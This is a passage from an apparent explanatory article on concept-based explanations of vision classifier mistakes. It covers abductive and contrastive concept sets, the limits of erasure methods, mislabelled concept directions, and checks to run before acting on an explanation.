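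To find the concepts involved in mistakes, Hu and colleagues take pairs of words, such as "wheels" and "ears", and check which is closer to each image's mapped vector. They then compare the results for correctly and incorrectly classified images. Ten of the 72 comparisons relevant to trucks differed by 0.25 to 0.45 between trucks with encoder errors and correctly classified trucks. Eight of the ten involved "wheels" or "text", so Hu and colleagues suspect that the model handles these concepts badly. But only eight trucks had encoder errors, so a single picture can shift a result by 0.125. They also did not test whether changing the wheels or text would change the prediction.

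The same comparisons can flag likely mistakes while the classifier is in use, when the right answer is unknown, but the results were poor. The method detected 50% to 100% of the mistakes in each class, but there were only about 40 misclassified images in total. The reported overall detection rate was 16.3%, which cannot be an average of the class rates. For horses and similar animals, the method also flagged 92% of the correct classifications as mistakes.

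### Minimal sets of concepts

A prediction may depend on several concepts together, so removing them one at a time can miss the cause. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for two kinds of concept sets. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Neither kind of set contains unnecessary concepts.

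Suppose a network misclassifies a truck as a car because of three concepts, "taxi" (3 points), "van" (2) and "road" (1), and the prediction holds as long as at least 4 points remain.

- The abductive explanations are {taxi, van}, with 5 points, and {taxi, road}, with 4.
- The contrastive explanations are {taxi}, whose removal leaves 3 points, and {van, road}, whose removal also leaves 3.

Removing concepts one at a time would find "taxi" but miss the pair "van" and "road". Each abductive set shares at least one concept with each contrastive set. One of the paper's search algorithms uses this relationship to avoid trying every combination.

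Canizales and colleagues map the encoder's vector into CLIP's space, erase concepts there, map the vector back and run the classifier's head on the result. They tested CLIP, two ResNet-18 classifiers and two VGG19 classifiers on RIVAL10 and on satellite photographs, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 words. A single image could have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but for most of the behaviours they studied, such as "deer classified as cars", ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image.

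For trucks that a ResNet-18 misclassified, the most common contrastive explanations were "Civic" (75% of images), "taxi" (70%) and "van" (65%). Erasing any one of these concepts changed the prediction, which is stronger evidence than a list of large contributions. The new prediction wasn't necessarily "truck", since a change to any other class counted. The result depends on how the concept is erased. With a different erasure method, "Civic" was an explanation for only 38% of images, and with a third, the second most common explanation was "whip".

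The method also can't prove that the set of concepts in an abductive explanation is sufficient, because that would require trying every combination of the remaining concepts, which is impossible with hundreds of words. Canizales and colleagues instead assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original one. They tested this by restoring up to ten random concepts. The prediction stayed the same in 99% of cases for the best of eight behaviours but only 53% for the worst. Contrastive explanations don't have this problem, because the method erases the set and checks that the prediction changes.

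Some of the labels are plainly wrong. For satellite photographs of annual crops, keeping only the direction labelled "ghost" preserved a VGG19's prediction on 86% of images, and keeping only the one labelled "jacket" preserved it on 88%. These directions evidently contain information that the classifier can use, but the labels don't describe it. So an intervention can show that a direction matters without showing that its label is right.

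Canizales and colleagues also edited the pictures themselves, using an image generator to remove the concepts named in several contrastive explanations, such as the sea and freight around a ship or the marsh around a frog. The networks still assigned 96% of the edited pictures to the original class. The encoders' vectors also still contained the removed concepts, and Canizales and colleagues conclude that the encoders may infer them from context. Another possibility is that the direction for "sea" partly represents ships. Erasing that direction would then remove some of the ship too, and the explanation would wrongly attribute the result to the water.

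### Before acting on an explanation

Before adding training pictures of geese against the sky to correct the goose error, a developer should check that the label "aircraft, tail" holds on new images, using the kinds of tests described in the previous section. If the feature also activates strongly on herons and kites, its label is too narrow, and pictures of geese alone may not be enough. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) checks sparse latents visually by changing one latent and reconstructing the image, so that a user can see what the latent represents.

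The developer also needs an intervention that changes the output. Suppressing the aircraft feature should change the prediction from "wing" to "goose", while suppressing other features of similar importance should not. Replacing the sky in the photograph would test whether the background matters. Klotz and colleagues use edited photographs to test whether latents respond to an attribute, and they leave controlling a prediction through those latents as a separate step for future work.

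Even a successful intervention can cause new mistakes. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a classifier that confused barbershops with barber chairs. Giving both classes the same value for one shared concept corrected 5 predictions in a sample of 100 but introduced 2 new errors. The developer should therefore also test any correction on pictures the classifier already gets right, including pictures of real aircraft wings.
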